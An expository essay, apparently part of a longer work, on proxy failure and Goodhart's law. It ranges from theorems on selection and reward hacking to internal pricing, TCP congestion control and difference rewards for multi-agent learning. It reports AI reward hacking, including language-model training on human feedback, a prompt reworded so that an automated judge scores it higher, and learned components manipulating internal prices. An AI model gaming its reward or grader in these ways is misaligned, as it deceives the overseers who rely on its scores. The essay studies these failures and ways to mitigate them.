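Kwa and colleagues give an example of how a light-tailed proxy can fail when its error depends on the goal value, G. Suppose G is normal with variance 1, and the score equals G except when G is between −1 and 1, where the score also includes normal noise with mean zero and variance 4. Almost all very high scores come from the noisy options, so the average G among the top scorers can't keep growing as the threshold rises. They put the limit of that average at 0. It should be 1, because the noisy options with G closest to 1 are the most likely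 to pass a high threshold, but the average stops improving in either case.

### How selective can one safely be?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) measures the strength of optimisation by the fraction of options selected. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the proxy's error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, selection can become harmful once this fraction falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options.

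If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options is risky. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Selection can be much stricter if the errors are normally distributed. By a rough rule in the same paper, a correlation of 0.99 would then be enough to pick out the best option in 50 billion.

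The harm arises because, under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high threshold, so when it does pass, it usually passes by more. The highest scores among the options that pass therefore tend to belong to the worse ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations will change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between estimated and true satisfaction was 0.8. The best version had a true satisfaction score of 56,539. The version with the highest estimate, 61,099, had a true score of 986. This is a toy model, but many people would accept a metric with a correlation of 0.8, and here choosing the version with the highest estimate meant losing 98% of the achievable satisfaction.

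The effect of a heavy tail depends on whether it belongs to the goal or the error, and on which options have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worst options have the largest errors, and a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the average goal value to a quarter, and in another with a lighter tail, it cuts it to a sixteenth.

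### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also mislead without any noise if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of L attributes that each add to true utility. The proxy includes only J of them (J < L). Each attribute has a minimum value, and all of them draw on a limited resource, so beyond some point increasing one attribute reduces another. An optimiser then raises the proxy as far as the resource allows.

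Their example is a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. To add some figures, suppose none can fall below zero and the platform starts with 3 each for revenue and quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. Its proxy counts only revenue and quality. Optimising the proxy helps at first, because moving all four to 5 raises the total to 20. But the optimiser keeps increasing revenue and quality until each is about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

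If the process settles, every omitted attribute must end at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could lower one a little further and raise the proxy again. This could do little harm if the omitted attributes don't matter much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then give two conditions under which optimizing the proxy is a disaster. First, for every level of utility u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. True utility then ends up no higher than u, however low u is. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, because each extra unit of revenue adds less utility while each unit of well-being given up for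 it takes away more.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak to guarantee that optimising a proxy causes harm, because the minimum values may prevent it. In Neth's example, utility is happiness plus beauty, the constraint is 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, neither value can be negative, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimising the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Compactness holds whatever the starting point, but utility falls if the world started with 3 units of each and rises slightly if it started with 2 of each.

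The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. A proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth prefers two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, every state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today, so maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. The world that started with 2 of each meets Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance.

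These conditions describe the problem better than compactness does, though Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. Once we know that the omitted attributes will fall to their minimum and that this would be worse than today, little remains to be proved. The condition is still useful because it gives a designer something definite to check. A university department that counts publications, for example, can check whether any number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant.

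Neth also suggests measuring the loss. In the happiness example, the best possible total is about 6.64, and relying on the proxy lowers it by 2.4. A way of measuring beauty is worthwhile if using it lowers the total by less than that.

### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, in opposite orders, and *unhackable* if no such pair exists. Ties don't count as opposite orders, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some differences between policies that matter to the goal, as long as it never reverses one.

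Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because leaving out only the kitchen doesn't reverse any of the owner's rankings.

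This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy is to clean only the attic, which scores 1 point on the proxy and is worth 1 point to the owner. Another is to clean the kitchen and toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. On average, that scores 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner, so the two measures rank the policies in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable over all *stochastic* policies, which may choose actions at random, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward.

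The argument is simplest when the agent can pick a policy at random at the start and keep to it. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. For any third policy, choosing the best policy with some probability α, and the worst one otherwise, earns the same true reward as the third policy. Doing so with some probability β earns the same proxy reward. If α and β differ, a probability halfway between them gives a mixture that beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. So α and β must be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically. A longer proof covers agents that choose again at each step. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

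If the list of policies is finite, however, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. This supports the earlier point that a simple objective can rank a fixed set of staircases but not everything a stair-builder might do.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is very strict. A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever find it. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward ranks washing dishes higher. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares just two policies, the one that optimises the proxy and a trusted reference policy,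 which makes its guarantee more achievable.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also start from a reference policy, meaning some familiar pattern of behaviour. In their view, people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under that policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy but getting less true reward than the reference policy does. They observed it in simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and in training a language model on human feedback.

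They then prove a lower bound on the true result. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the familiar policy, and measure all gains in standard deviations under that policy. The gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² measures how much the new policy changes the situations the system gets into. To calculate it, take the change in how often each situation occurs, square it, divide by the old frequency, and add up the results. A situation that goes from 1% of the time to 11% adds 1 to the total. One that never occurred before makes the total infinite, and the guarantee disappears.

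For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees some true improvement until χ² reaches about 1.3 if the correlation r is 0.5, about 5.3 if it is 0.9, and about 50 if it is 0.99. The same result shows that the right penalty for unfamiliar behaviour is proportional to √(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result. Estimating r is difficult in practice because it requires some way of measuring the true reward, at least under familiar behaviour.

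How far a model moves from its familiar behaviour doesn't fully measure the danger. A common way to optimise without retraining a model is *best-of-n*, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof that this moves the output distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 1.4 for ten outputs and 7.5 for 5,000. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that the scorer wrongly gives the top score. The best of ten will have the flaw about 1% of the time, and the best of 5,000 over 99% of the time. If the scorer's only mistake were to add the same number of points to every output, the ranking would stay the same and no value of n would do any harm.

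Small changes can also have large effects on a score. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt used vocabulary that an automated judge scored higher. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

One way to catch such problems is to track the correlation between proxy and true reward during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) does this over a moving window and treats a drift from 1 towards 0 as a warning. This is sensible but may give false alarms. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, the correlation among the best options falls to zero while performance on the goal keeps improving, so it is worth checking whether the true reward has dropped.

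### Is proxy failure a general law?

John, Caldwell, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* that these divergences are all cases of a single phenomenon, which they call *proxy failure*. They claim that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy worse. They find examples in brains, economies and evolution, and conclude that every goal-oriented system runs this risk, though they don't claim that the failure is always complete.

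A published commentary welcomes the ambition but questions the language of goals and agents, because what counts as failure depends on whose goal it is. An addiction is a failure for a person with long-term plans, but the brain's dopamine system may be working as it should. The commentary recasts proxy failure as a feature of *adaptive control*, the branch of engineering that deals with control under uncertain or changing conditions. A controller relies on a signal about the state of its target. If the target also adapts, there are two controllers adjusting to each other, and the target can change until the signal no longer carries the information the first one needs.

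This describes cobra breeders very well, and perhaps also a component that learns what its supervisor rewards. It doesn't fit the regressional effect, where a score is misleading even though nothing responds to it. "Proxy failure" is therefore a useful name for a family of problems, but they probably don't all have the same mechanism. Whose failure it is matters less for a system's components, because the overall objective is the standard for all of them.

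### How hard does the optimiser push?

Most of the alarming theorems describe optimisation without limit. Kwa and colleagues let the required score go to infinity in their selection theorem, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the optimiser run until the proxy can go no higher. Neth points out that results of this kind do not show how soon problems begin. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about how strongly the proxy is optimised, which is why their condition is so hard to meet.

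*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless specifying the proxy took an astronomical amount of information. But it also proves that, under certain conditions, even a little information about the true reward is enough to specify a proxy that improves on the present, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

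The obvious way to use such a proxy is to stop optimizing it before it does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method for doing this by choosing how strongly to select among outputs. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the better options, also limit how strongly the proxy is optimized. Neth suggests stopping whenever true utility falls and looking for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can take a while to find out. For example, YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos still looked like a mistake after three weeks.

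Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose replacing the proxy before it goes wrong. At each stage, the proxy should cover the attributes where a little more of the shared resource would do the most good. If the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up, small gains in such a proxy are gains in the goal. The optimiser could also hold the omitted attributes fixed, and then gains in the proxy would be gains in the goal however strongly it optimised. Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything, and it is hard to hold something fixed without measuring it.

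How strongly a component optimises depends largely on how many options it can reach. McKean's delivery department can safely use a crude proxy to choose between rail and trucks if someone has checked that the proxy ranks those two correctly. A proxy can also be safe over a longer list if the component sticks to familiar kinds of options and the proxy's largest possible error is small compared with the differences that matter. A department that can invent its own delivery methods has neither protection, and the better it is at inventing them, the sooner it will find one that the proxy overrates.

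## Can internal prices make separate choices add up?

A department that maximises its own gain follows a proxy that omits what its choices cost everyone else. When that cost comes entirely from using up something shared, such as floor space or machine time, the firm can correct the proxy by charging each department a single price per unit. The department then maximises its gain minus the charge.

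Suppose departments A and B share 6 units of machine time. A gains 12a − a² from a units and B gains 8b − b² from b units, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The overall objective G is the sum of the two gains. If machine time is free, A asks for 6 units and B for 4, and someone has to turn down requests for 4 units. Serving either department in full first gives G = 36, while an equal split gives G = 42.

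At a price of 4, A maximises 12a − a² − 4a. A little more machine time is worth 12 − 2a per unit to A, so A requests 4 units, where this value has fallen to the price. For B the value is 8 − 2b per unit, which falls to 4 at 2 units, so B requests 2. The requests now add up to 6, and G is 32 + 12 = 44.

No other split does better. After paying, A keeps 32 − 16 = 16 and B keeps 12 − 8 = 4, and neither could keep more at this price. So under any split, their combined gains before paying are at most 20 plus 4 for each unit used. With all 6 units used, that limit is 44, which this split reaches (32 + 12 = 44). A can choose how much to use without any information about G or B.

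The 4 is the *shadow price* of machine time, the rate at which G would rise if slightly more time were available. A full seventh unit would add 3.5 to G, because the value of extra time falls from 4 to 3 as the departments use that unit.

RAND's analysts knew the principle. Marshall (1953), in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, proved a simple case of the theorem behind Hitch's "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. For a more general case, Marshall referred readers to Kenneth Arrow's work on welfare economics, which links market prices to efficient allocations.

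### Finding the price

Calculating the price of 4 required both departments' gain formulas, which a head office wouldn't normally have. *Dual decomposition* finds the price without those formulas by turning the problem of choosing quantities into one of choosing a price.

For any price p, take the value of the 6 available units at that price and add what the two departments would keep after paying. By the argument above, this total is a ceiling on G. It is 52 at a price of zero, 46 at a price of 2, and 44 at a price of 4, where the departments' choices bring G up to it. The right price is therefore the one with the lowest ceiling. The slope of the ceiling is the supply minus the total request, so head office can tell which way to move the price by comparing the two.

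Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, built this into an algorithm for computer networks. For the two departments it would run as follows:

1. Head office announces a price, which can start at zero.
2. Each department works out the quantity that maximises its own gain minus the charge, and reports only that quantity.
3. Head office changes the price to max(0, p + γ(a + b − 6)), where γ is a step size. The price rises if the departments ask for too much and falls if they ask for too little.
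4. The departments reply to the new price, and the cycle repeats until the requests match the supply, or until the price is zero and there is some to spare.

With γ = 0.5, the price rises from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and the total request falls from 10 to 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25. With γ = 2, the price jumps from 0 to 8, where the departments request only 2 units, then drops back to 0, and this cycle repeats forever.

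Low and Lapsley proved that the method finds the best allocation if the steps are small enough and every user's gains are strictly concave, meaning each extra unit is worth less than the last. The more users share the busiest link, the smaller the steps must be. The method also works when users reply late or use old prices, as long as the gaps between updates don't grow without limit. But requests may exceed supply until the price settles, in which case some users have to wait.

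Head office could adjust quantities instead of prices. It might start by giving each department 3 units of machine time and asking what a little more would be worth. A would answer 6 per unit and B 2, so head office would move time from B to A until the answers matched. In *Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (2007), a survey of network design, Chiang, Low and colleagues call this primal decomposition.

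### How the internet shares its capacity

Computers on the internet followed rules much like these for about a decade before anyone worked out what the rules were maximising. Van Jacobson invented the congestion control in TCP, the internet's transmission control protocol, in 1988, citing earlier work by several mathematicians, including Frank Kelly. According to *Design and optimization of communication networks*, a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, that citation first prompted Kelly to ask whether the internet's algorithms were jointly solving a large optimisation problem.

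TCP runs on the sending and receiving computers. In *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, Kelly describes how, when an overloaded link loses packets of data, the receiver reports the loss and the sender slows down. The sender then speeds up gradually until another packet is lost. In the common version, TCP Reno, the sender allows one more packet in transit after each round trip and halves the number allowed after a loss.

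A sender measures its own rate and the total congestion along its path. It can't detect which link is congested or how fast other senders are sending. A link measures only its own traffic and queue. In TCP Reno, the share of packets lost measures congestion and acts as the price, and the price of a path is roughly the sum of the prices of its links.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied a simplified version, in which each sender steadily raises its rate and cuts it in proportion to the congestion signals it receives. They proved that the rates settle at the maximum of

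Σ w<sub>r</sub> log x<sub>r</sub> − Σ C<sub>j</sub>(y<sub>j</sub>),

where x<sub>r</sub> is the rate of sender r, w<sub>r</sub> is a weight that sets how quickly r speeds up, y<sub>j</sub> is the traffic on link j, and C<sub>j</sub> is the cost of congestion there. The proof shows that this quantity keeps rising until the rates reach its only maximum, so they can't cycle or get stuck elsewhere.

The logarithms make the result *proportionally fair*. With equal weights, no other set of rates with the same congestion cost would give some senders percentage gains that outweigh the others' percentage losses. Suppose two links can each carry 1 unit of traffic. One long connection uses both links, and each link also has a short connection of its own. The long connection gets 1/3 and each short one gets 2/3. Each link's price is 1.5, so the long connection faces a total price of 3. Cutting it off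 would raise total traffic from 1.67 to 2, but the logarithm of a rate falls without limit as the rate approaches zero, so the optimum never cuts anyone off.

Chiang and colleagues extend the analysis to protocols in use, and treat each as maximising the sum of the senders' utilities, Σ U<sub>s</sub>(x<sub>s</sub>), within the capacity of every link. The engineers hadn't written down these utilities, but the sending rule implies them, because the slope of U at a given rate is the price at which the sender would settle on that rate. Reno's rate is 1/(T√p) in suitable units, where T is the round-trip time and p is the loss rate. *Control of communication networks* (2008) explains that its utility function is therefore −1/(T²x). At the same loss rate, a connection with twice the round-trip time gets half the speed, which is not obviously desirable.

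The theory led to a new protocol, FAST TCP, which broke world records for data transfer. It also explains why giving every link the same amount of extra capacity can reduce total traffic, as Chiang and colleagues report. Total utility still rises, but the senders were not maximising traffic. An operator who cares about traffic has a proxy problem that adjusting prices can't fix, because prices can only coordinate the objectives that the components already have.

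Everyone also has to face the same price. If A paid 2 per unit of machine time and B paid 6, they would ask for 5 and 1, which still adds up to 6, but G would be 42 instead of 44. Something similar happens when Reno shares a network with TCP Vegas, which responds to queueing delay instead of lost packets. Chiang and colleagues note that such a mixture generally doesn't maximise total utility and may have several resting points. The loss is limited if the signals are similar. For example, if the steepest signal rises at most twice as fast as the flattest, total utility is still at least half of the best possible.

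### When no price works

All of this relies on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the departments gain a² and b², so that each extra unit is worth more than the last, and that each can request up to 6 units. Both would request all 6 units if the price were below 6 and none if it were above 6. At exactly 6, each is indifferent between the two. The best plan gives all 6 units to one department, for a gain of 36, but no price determines which one. As the adjustment algorithm changed the price, total requests would keep jumping between 12 units and none.

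If 9 units were available and each department could still use only 6, the best plan would give one department 6 and the other 3, for a gain of 45. But no price would make a department ask for 3, because at any price it does better with either 6 or none.

Checking whether extra units are worth the same in both departments doesn't help either. With 6 units to share, a split of 3 each passes that test but gives a gain of 18, the lowest of any split that uses all the machine time. Chiang and colleagues describe convexity, the general form of the diminishing-returns condition, as the dividing line between optimisation problems that people can solve efficiently and those they can't. RAND's *Increasing returns in military production functions* (1966) contrasts quotations from Mao Zedong and Hitch to ask where marginal analysis suits military problems, and when analysts must first establish the relevant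 level of resources. In the example with a² and b², someone has to compare the two whole plans or choose between them at random.

Side effects are easier to deal with if somebody notices them, because the firm can then charge for them. If A's use of the machine in the original example makes noise that costs a third department 6 per unit, A and B still take 4 and 2 units at a price of 4, but the overall gain falls from 44 to 20. The best split is now 2.5 units for A and 3.5 for B, which is worth 24.5. The firm can achieve this by charging both departments 1 per unit for machine time and A another 6 per unit for noise. McKean's delivery department needed similar charges for its effects on the plant. These charges resemble the difference reward, which pays a component the overall result minus the result without its contribution.

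McKean expected internal prices to work much better for some goods than for others. Soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance will look after it much as the Defense Department would like. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the allowance, their choices might serve the department's aims rather badly, because a soldier who economised on grenades would keep the savings while the rest of the unit shared the danger.

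Prices also fail if components can manipulate them. Suppose A works out how its requests affect the price, while B keeps replying honestly. A does best by understating its needs so that it gets 2⅔ units at a price of 1⅓. It then keeps about 21.3 after paying, instead of 16, but G falls from 44 to about 40.4. If A's manager doesn't care about the charge, A will ask for 6 units whatever the price.

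Kelly's proofs assume that users don't anticipate their own effect on the price, which is reasonable when there are many users but not when a firm has only two departments. The loss from strategic behavior may still be tolerable. When users bid for a resource and each receives a share in proportion to its bid, strategic bidding reduces the total by at most 25% of the best possible total. On the internet, a sender could also run different software. Kelly discusses a research protocol called MulTCP, which lets one connection behave much like m ordinary ones and so take roughly m times the capacity at the same packet loss rate. The internet's implicit objective therefore depends on senders not all choosing a larger m.

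### A market inside a single AI

Strategic behaviour would matter less if one mind made all the decisions. In the discussion of *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, a commenter imagined an AI in sole charge of a vast number of robots but unable to plan all their movements jointly. It could set up an internal "free market" with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else. It would then consider its decisions one at a time, looking for changes that "make money" at those prices and updating the prices as it went. If it noticed that an activity caused pollution, it could invent a pollution allowance and price that too. Because the market would only be a method of calculation, no one would be hiding information or arguing about who got the money.

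This deals with strategic reporting as long as the decisions are steps in one calculation. If the AI instead delegates the decisions to trained components that pursue their own profits, those components may learn to move prices in their favour, as A did.

The commenter also pointed out that firms rarely use such prices internally, though they lead to much better decisions. The commenter's example, a couch that takes up 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square metres and so is charged 0.1% of the upkeep, uses an average cost rather than a shadow price. In a half-empty warehouse, the shadow price of the couch's floor space is zero, and a manager who removed the couch to save the charge would gain the firm nothing. In a full warehouse, the shadow price could be far more than 0.1% of the upkeep.

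Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe similar learning systems, in which an agent's actions come from an internal market of sub-agents. They propose dividing the agent's situation into separate "goods" so that sub-agents can specialise and work in parallel. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a later post by one of the pair, treats each layer of a simple neural network as a factory that buys the previous layer's output. The shadow prices of these outputs are the gradients that backpropagation, the standard training method, already computes.

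For instance, if the final output is worth 5 per unit and the last layer turns each unit of input into 3 units of output, each unit of input has a price of 15. When each layer adjusts its own settings to raise its profit at these prices, the whole network takes an ordinary training step towards its overall objective. The layers need no information about that objective beyond the prices. But a gradient gives the value of a small change, so these prices can't show whether a large, coordinated change would be better. The post also acknowledges that this method doesn't supply the objective at the end of the chain.

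Another commenter supported the virtual market with theorems from economics, provided that people never prefer less of a good to more and that their demand for it does not depend on who else has it. Diminishing returns are also necessary, as the example of the departments with a² and b² shows. The discussion focused on the condition that demand not depend on who else has the good.

The commenter's example was a handbag that a rich person buys because it is exclusive and a poorer person buys to look rich. The rich person then stops wanting the bag, so the poorer person does too, which makes it exclusive again. Shops still sell handbags, but the price never settles. Social media has the opposite problem. If people want to be on whichever of two sites the others use, there are two stable outcomes, and prices could support either.

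An AI's robots may well need compatible equipment. Suppose two teams produce 10 in total if both use metric screws, 6 if both use imperial, and nothing if they differ. If both use imperial, neither gains by switching alone. Pricing the side effect makes switching even less attractive, because the first team to switch would be charged for the other team's lost output. To reach the better outcome, the AI has to consider changing both teams at once, which is the kind of joint planning that the internal market was supposed to make unnecessary.

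Internal prices can handle some interdependence. Chiang and colleagues describe using "consistency prices" to separate senders' decisions when one sender's utility depends on other senders' rates, as in wireless networks where signals interfere. Each sender works with its own copy of the others' choices, and the prices bring the copies into agreement. This works best when the effects are smooth and somebody can write them down.

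Another objection from the same discussion was that finding the right price may take more computation than avoiding the problem. For example, an AI dealing with human society might have no practical way to price the damage an action would do to its reputation, because people respond in complicated and chaotic ways. The commenter who raised this objection thought the market idea was mostly right but preferred caution in such cases.

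## How should components be rewarded for a shared result?

Prices can coordinate components that compete for something scarce, such as machine time. But components often produce a single result together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed. A sale may depend on the product, the advertising and prompt delivery, and whoever sets objectives for the departments responsible has to decide how much credit each one gets.

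*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) compares two common ways of paying managers. One is a wage that managers keep only if they make the right decisions. This separates good managers from bad ones, but the head of the firm would have to know what all the right decisions were. The other is a share of the profit. The head then needs to know only the total profit, and every manager does better when the firm does. But when one manager decides badly, all of them lose in proportion to their shares, so the head can't tell from their pay who made the mistake.

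*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) addresses a similar problem for large groups of programs that each learn by trial and error from a reward. Wolpert and Tumer wanted rewards that each program could realistically learn to raise, and that would make G high if the programs succeeded. These two aims often conflict.

### Why the overall goal can be a poor reward

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system *factored* if every component's reward ranks that component's own actions as G does. Let a and a′ be two actions open to component i, and let z stand for what all the others do. The reward g<sub>i</sub> is factored if, for every a, a′ and z,

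g<sub>i</sub>(a, z) ≥ g<sub>i</sub>(a′, z) exactly when G(a, z) ≥ G(a′, z).

McKean's delivery department would meet this condition if it always preferred whichever of rail or trucks earned the firm more profit. The condition covers only changes that one component makes alone, and it doesn't account for how those changes affect the other components' rewards.

Rewarding every component with G itself is factored by definition, but it has the weakness of profit-sharing. Suppose a component's choice between two actions changes G by 1, while 100 other components are trying things out, each moving G up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the component has to try each action about 800 times for the difference of 1 to be twice its standard error. With 10,000 other components, it would have to try each action about 80,000 times.

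Wolpert and Tumer define *learnability* as the sensitivity of a component's reward to its own actions, divided by the reward's sensitivity to the other components' actions. It works as a signal-to-noise ratio. If every component receives the system's overall reward, G, learnability tends to fall as the system grows.

### Paying for the difference a component makes

The *difference reward* keeps the ranking and removes much of the noise. It is the overall result minus the result that would have occurred without the component's contribution:

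D<sub>i</sub>(a, z) = G(a, z) − G(c, z),

where c is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. Wolpert and colleagues call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

To check that it is factored, compare two actions while the others keep doing the same thing:

D<sub>i</sub>(a, z) − D<sub>i</sub>(a′, z) = G(a, z) − G(a′, z).

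The subtracted term cancels because it doesn't depend on what component i does. In the example with 100 noisy neighbours, where the effects add up, the subtraction also removes all of the noise, so one try of each action would be enough. Usually some noise remains. Tumer and Wolpert write in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a system generally can't be both factored and free of noise for every component.

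Suppose two robots choose between a site worth 10 and a site worth 6, and each site counts only once however many robots visit it. If each robot's reward is the value of the site it visits, both go to the first site and the total is 10. The difference reward instead gives each robot the total minus what the total would be without that robot. When both are at the first site, each gets 10 − 10 = 0, since the other would have covered the site anyway. A robot that moves to the second site gets 16 − 10 = 6, so one moves and the total rises to 16. Neither then gains by switching, because a robot that joins the other at its site gets 0.

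Splitting each site's value equally among its visitors would also work here, because 6 is more than half of 10. But if the first site were worth 14, each robot would get 7 by staying and only 6 by moving. Both would stay, for a total of 14 instead of 20. So equal shares aren't factored, even though they always add up to G.

Difference rewards don't generally add up to G. Two robots at the same site each get nothing, although together they earned 10. If a job worth 10 needs both robots, each gets the full 10. This would matter if the rewards came out of a budget. Groves points out that compensation can instead serve as a "success indicator", in which case it need not add up to any fixed share of the total.

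A firm may also have to deal with lying, since a division's manager can gain by sending head office false information. Groves derived rules that make truthful reports worthwhile. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes the Groves mechanism as giving participants their marginal contributions to G, so it is closely related to the difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer thought that designers of artificial systems could do without rules for honesty because they can choose each program's objective. This is reasonable for programs that pursue the reward they were given, but less so for a trained component that has learned some other objective.

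The default action c doesn't affect the ranking, but it can affect how fast components learn. Tumer and Wolpert recommend subtracting the average result over all the actions the component might have taken, which under mild approximations gives the highest learnability of any difference reward. They tested this on a problem with up to 1,000 faulty measuring devices, where the goal was to choose a subset whose errors cancel out. Each device had a program that decided whether to include it. After 200 steps, subtracting the average gave the best results, and with 1,000 devices it beat a simple search by a factor of about twenty. Subtracting the result for a fixed default action did less well, and gained no more from the extra devices than choosing at random did.

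When an action changes what other components do later, the subtracted term has to be calculated with those effects removed too. Wolpert and colleagues do this by resetting everything the component influenced to a fixed value, even if the resulting history could never have happened. They then only need to calculate G for the edited history, not work out how the system would have developed without the component.

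### An overcrowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people enjoy a bar only if it isn't too crowded. Each week, 168 programs each picked one of seven nights to attend. A night with x visitors was worth x·e<sup>−x/6</sup>, which is highest with six visitors, and G was the sum of these values over the week. Six visitors on each of the seven nights would make 42, so there were four times too many programs for every night to be ideal. Each program kept a running estimate of the reward for each night and usually picked a night with a high estimate, choosing less randomly over time.

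By week 2,000, programs that shared each night's value equally had spread themselves evenly over the week, and G averaged 3.25. G reached 6.01 with programs that received G as their reward, and 13.05 with programs that received difference rewards, close to the maximum of about 13.2. The programs that received G eventually found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as those with difference rewards.

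Equal shares fail because a seventh visitor lowers a night's value from 2.21 to 2.18 but still receives a share of 0.31. The difference reward for that visitor is −0.03, the change in the night's value that the visit causes. Calculating this reward also requires less information than calculating G, since a program needs to know only the attendance on its own night.

In the best arrangement, six nights have six visitors each and the other 132 programs all attend on the remaining night. None of those programs would gain by switching, because its difference reward is about zero there and would be slightly negative on any other night. If they were people, they might object to the crowding, but G doesn't count their evening as a loss. A difference reward is calculated from G, so it also leaves out anything that G leaves out.

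Difference rewards also helped in a problem that didn't involve crowding. In Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's test, 20 programs each controlled one item and tried to pack the items into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, programs with difference rewards used an average of 3.32 bins, while programs rewarded by the shared goal used 7.84. The choice of reward matters less for small groups. In the bar problem, the shared goal also worked well as a reward when there were few programs and one popular night.

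### When nobody can improve the result alone

Now suppose that a task's overall reward, G, is 10 if both robots are at site A, 12 if both are at site B, and 0 otherwise. If both are at A, each has a difference reward of 10, because the task would fail without it. A robot that moved to B alone would get nothing, so both stay at A, although each would get 12 if both moved to B. Rewarding each robot with G instead wouldn't help, because G would also fall from 10 to 0 if one robot moved alone.

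The robots are at a *component-wise optimum*, a state that no component can improve alone. A factored reward makes these states stable, even if better ones exist. Tumer and Wolpert describe such a point as a maximum along every axis but not necessarily in a diagonal direction.

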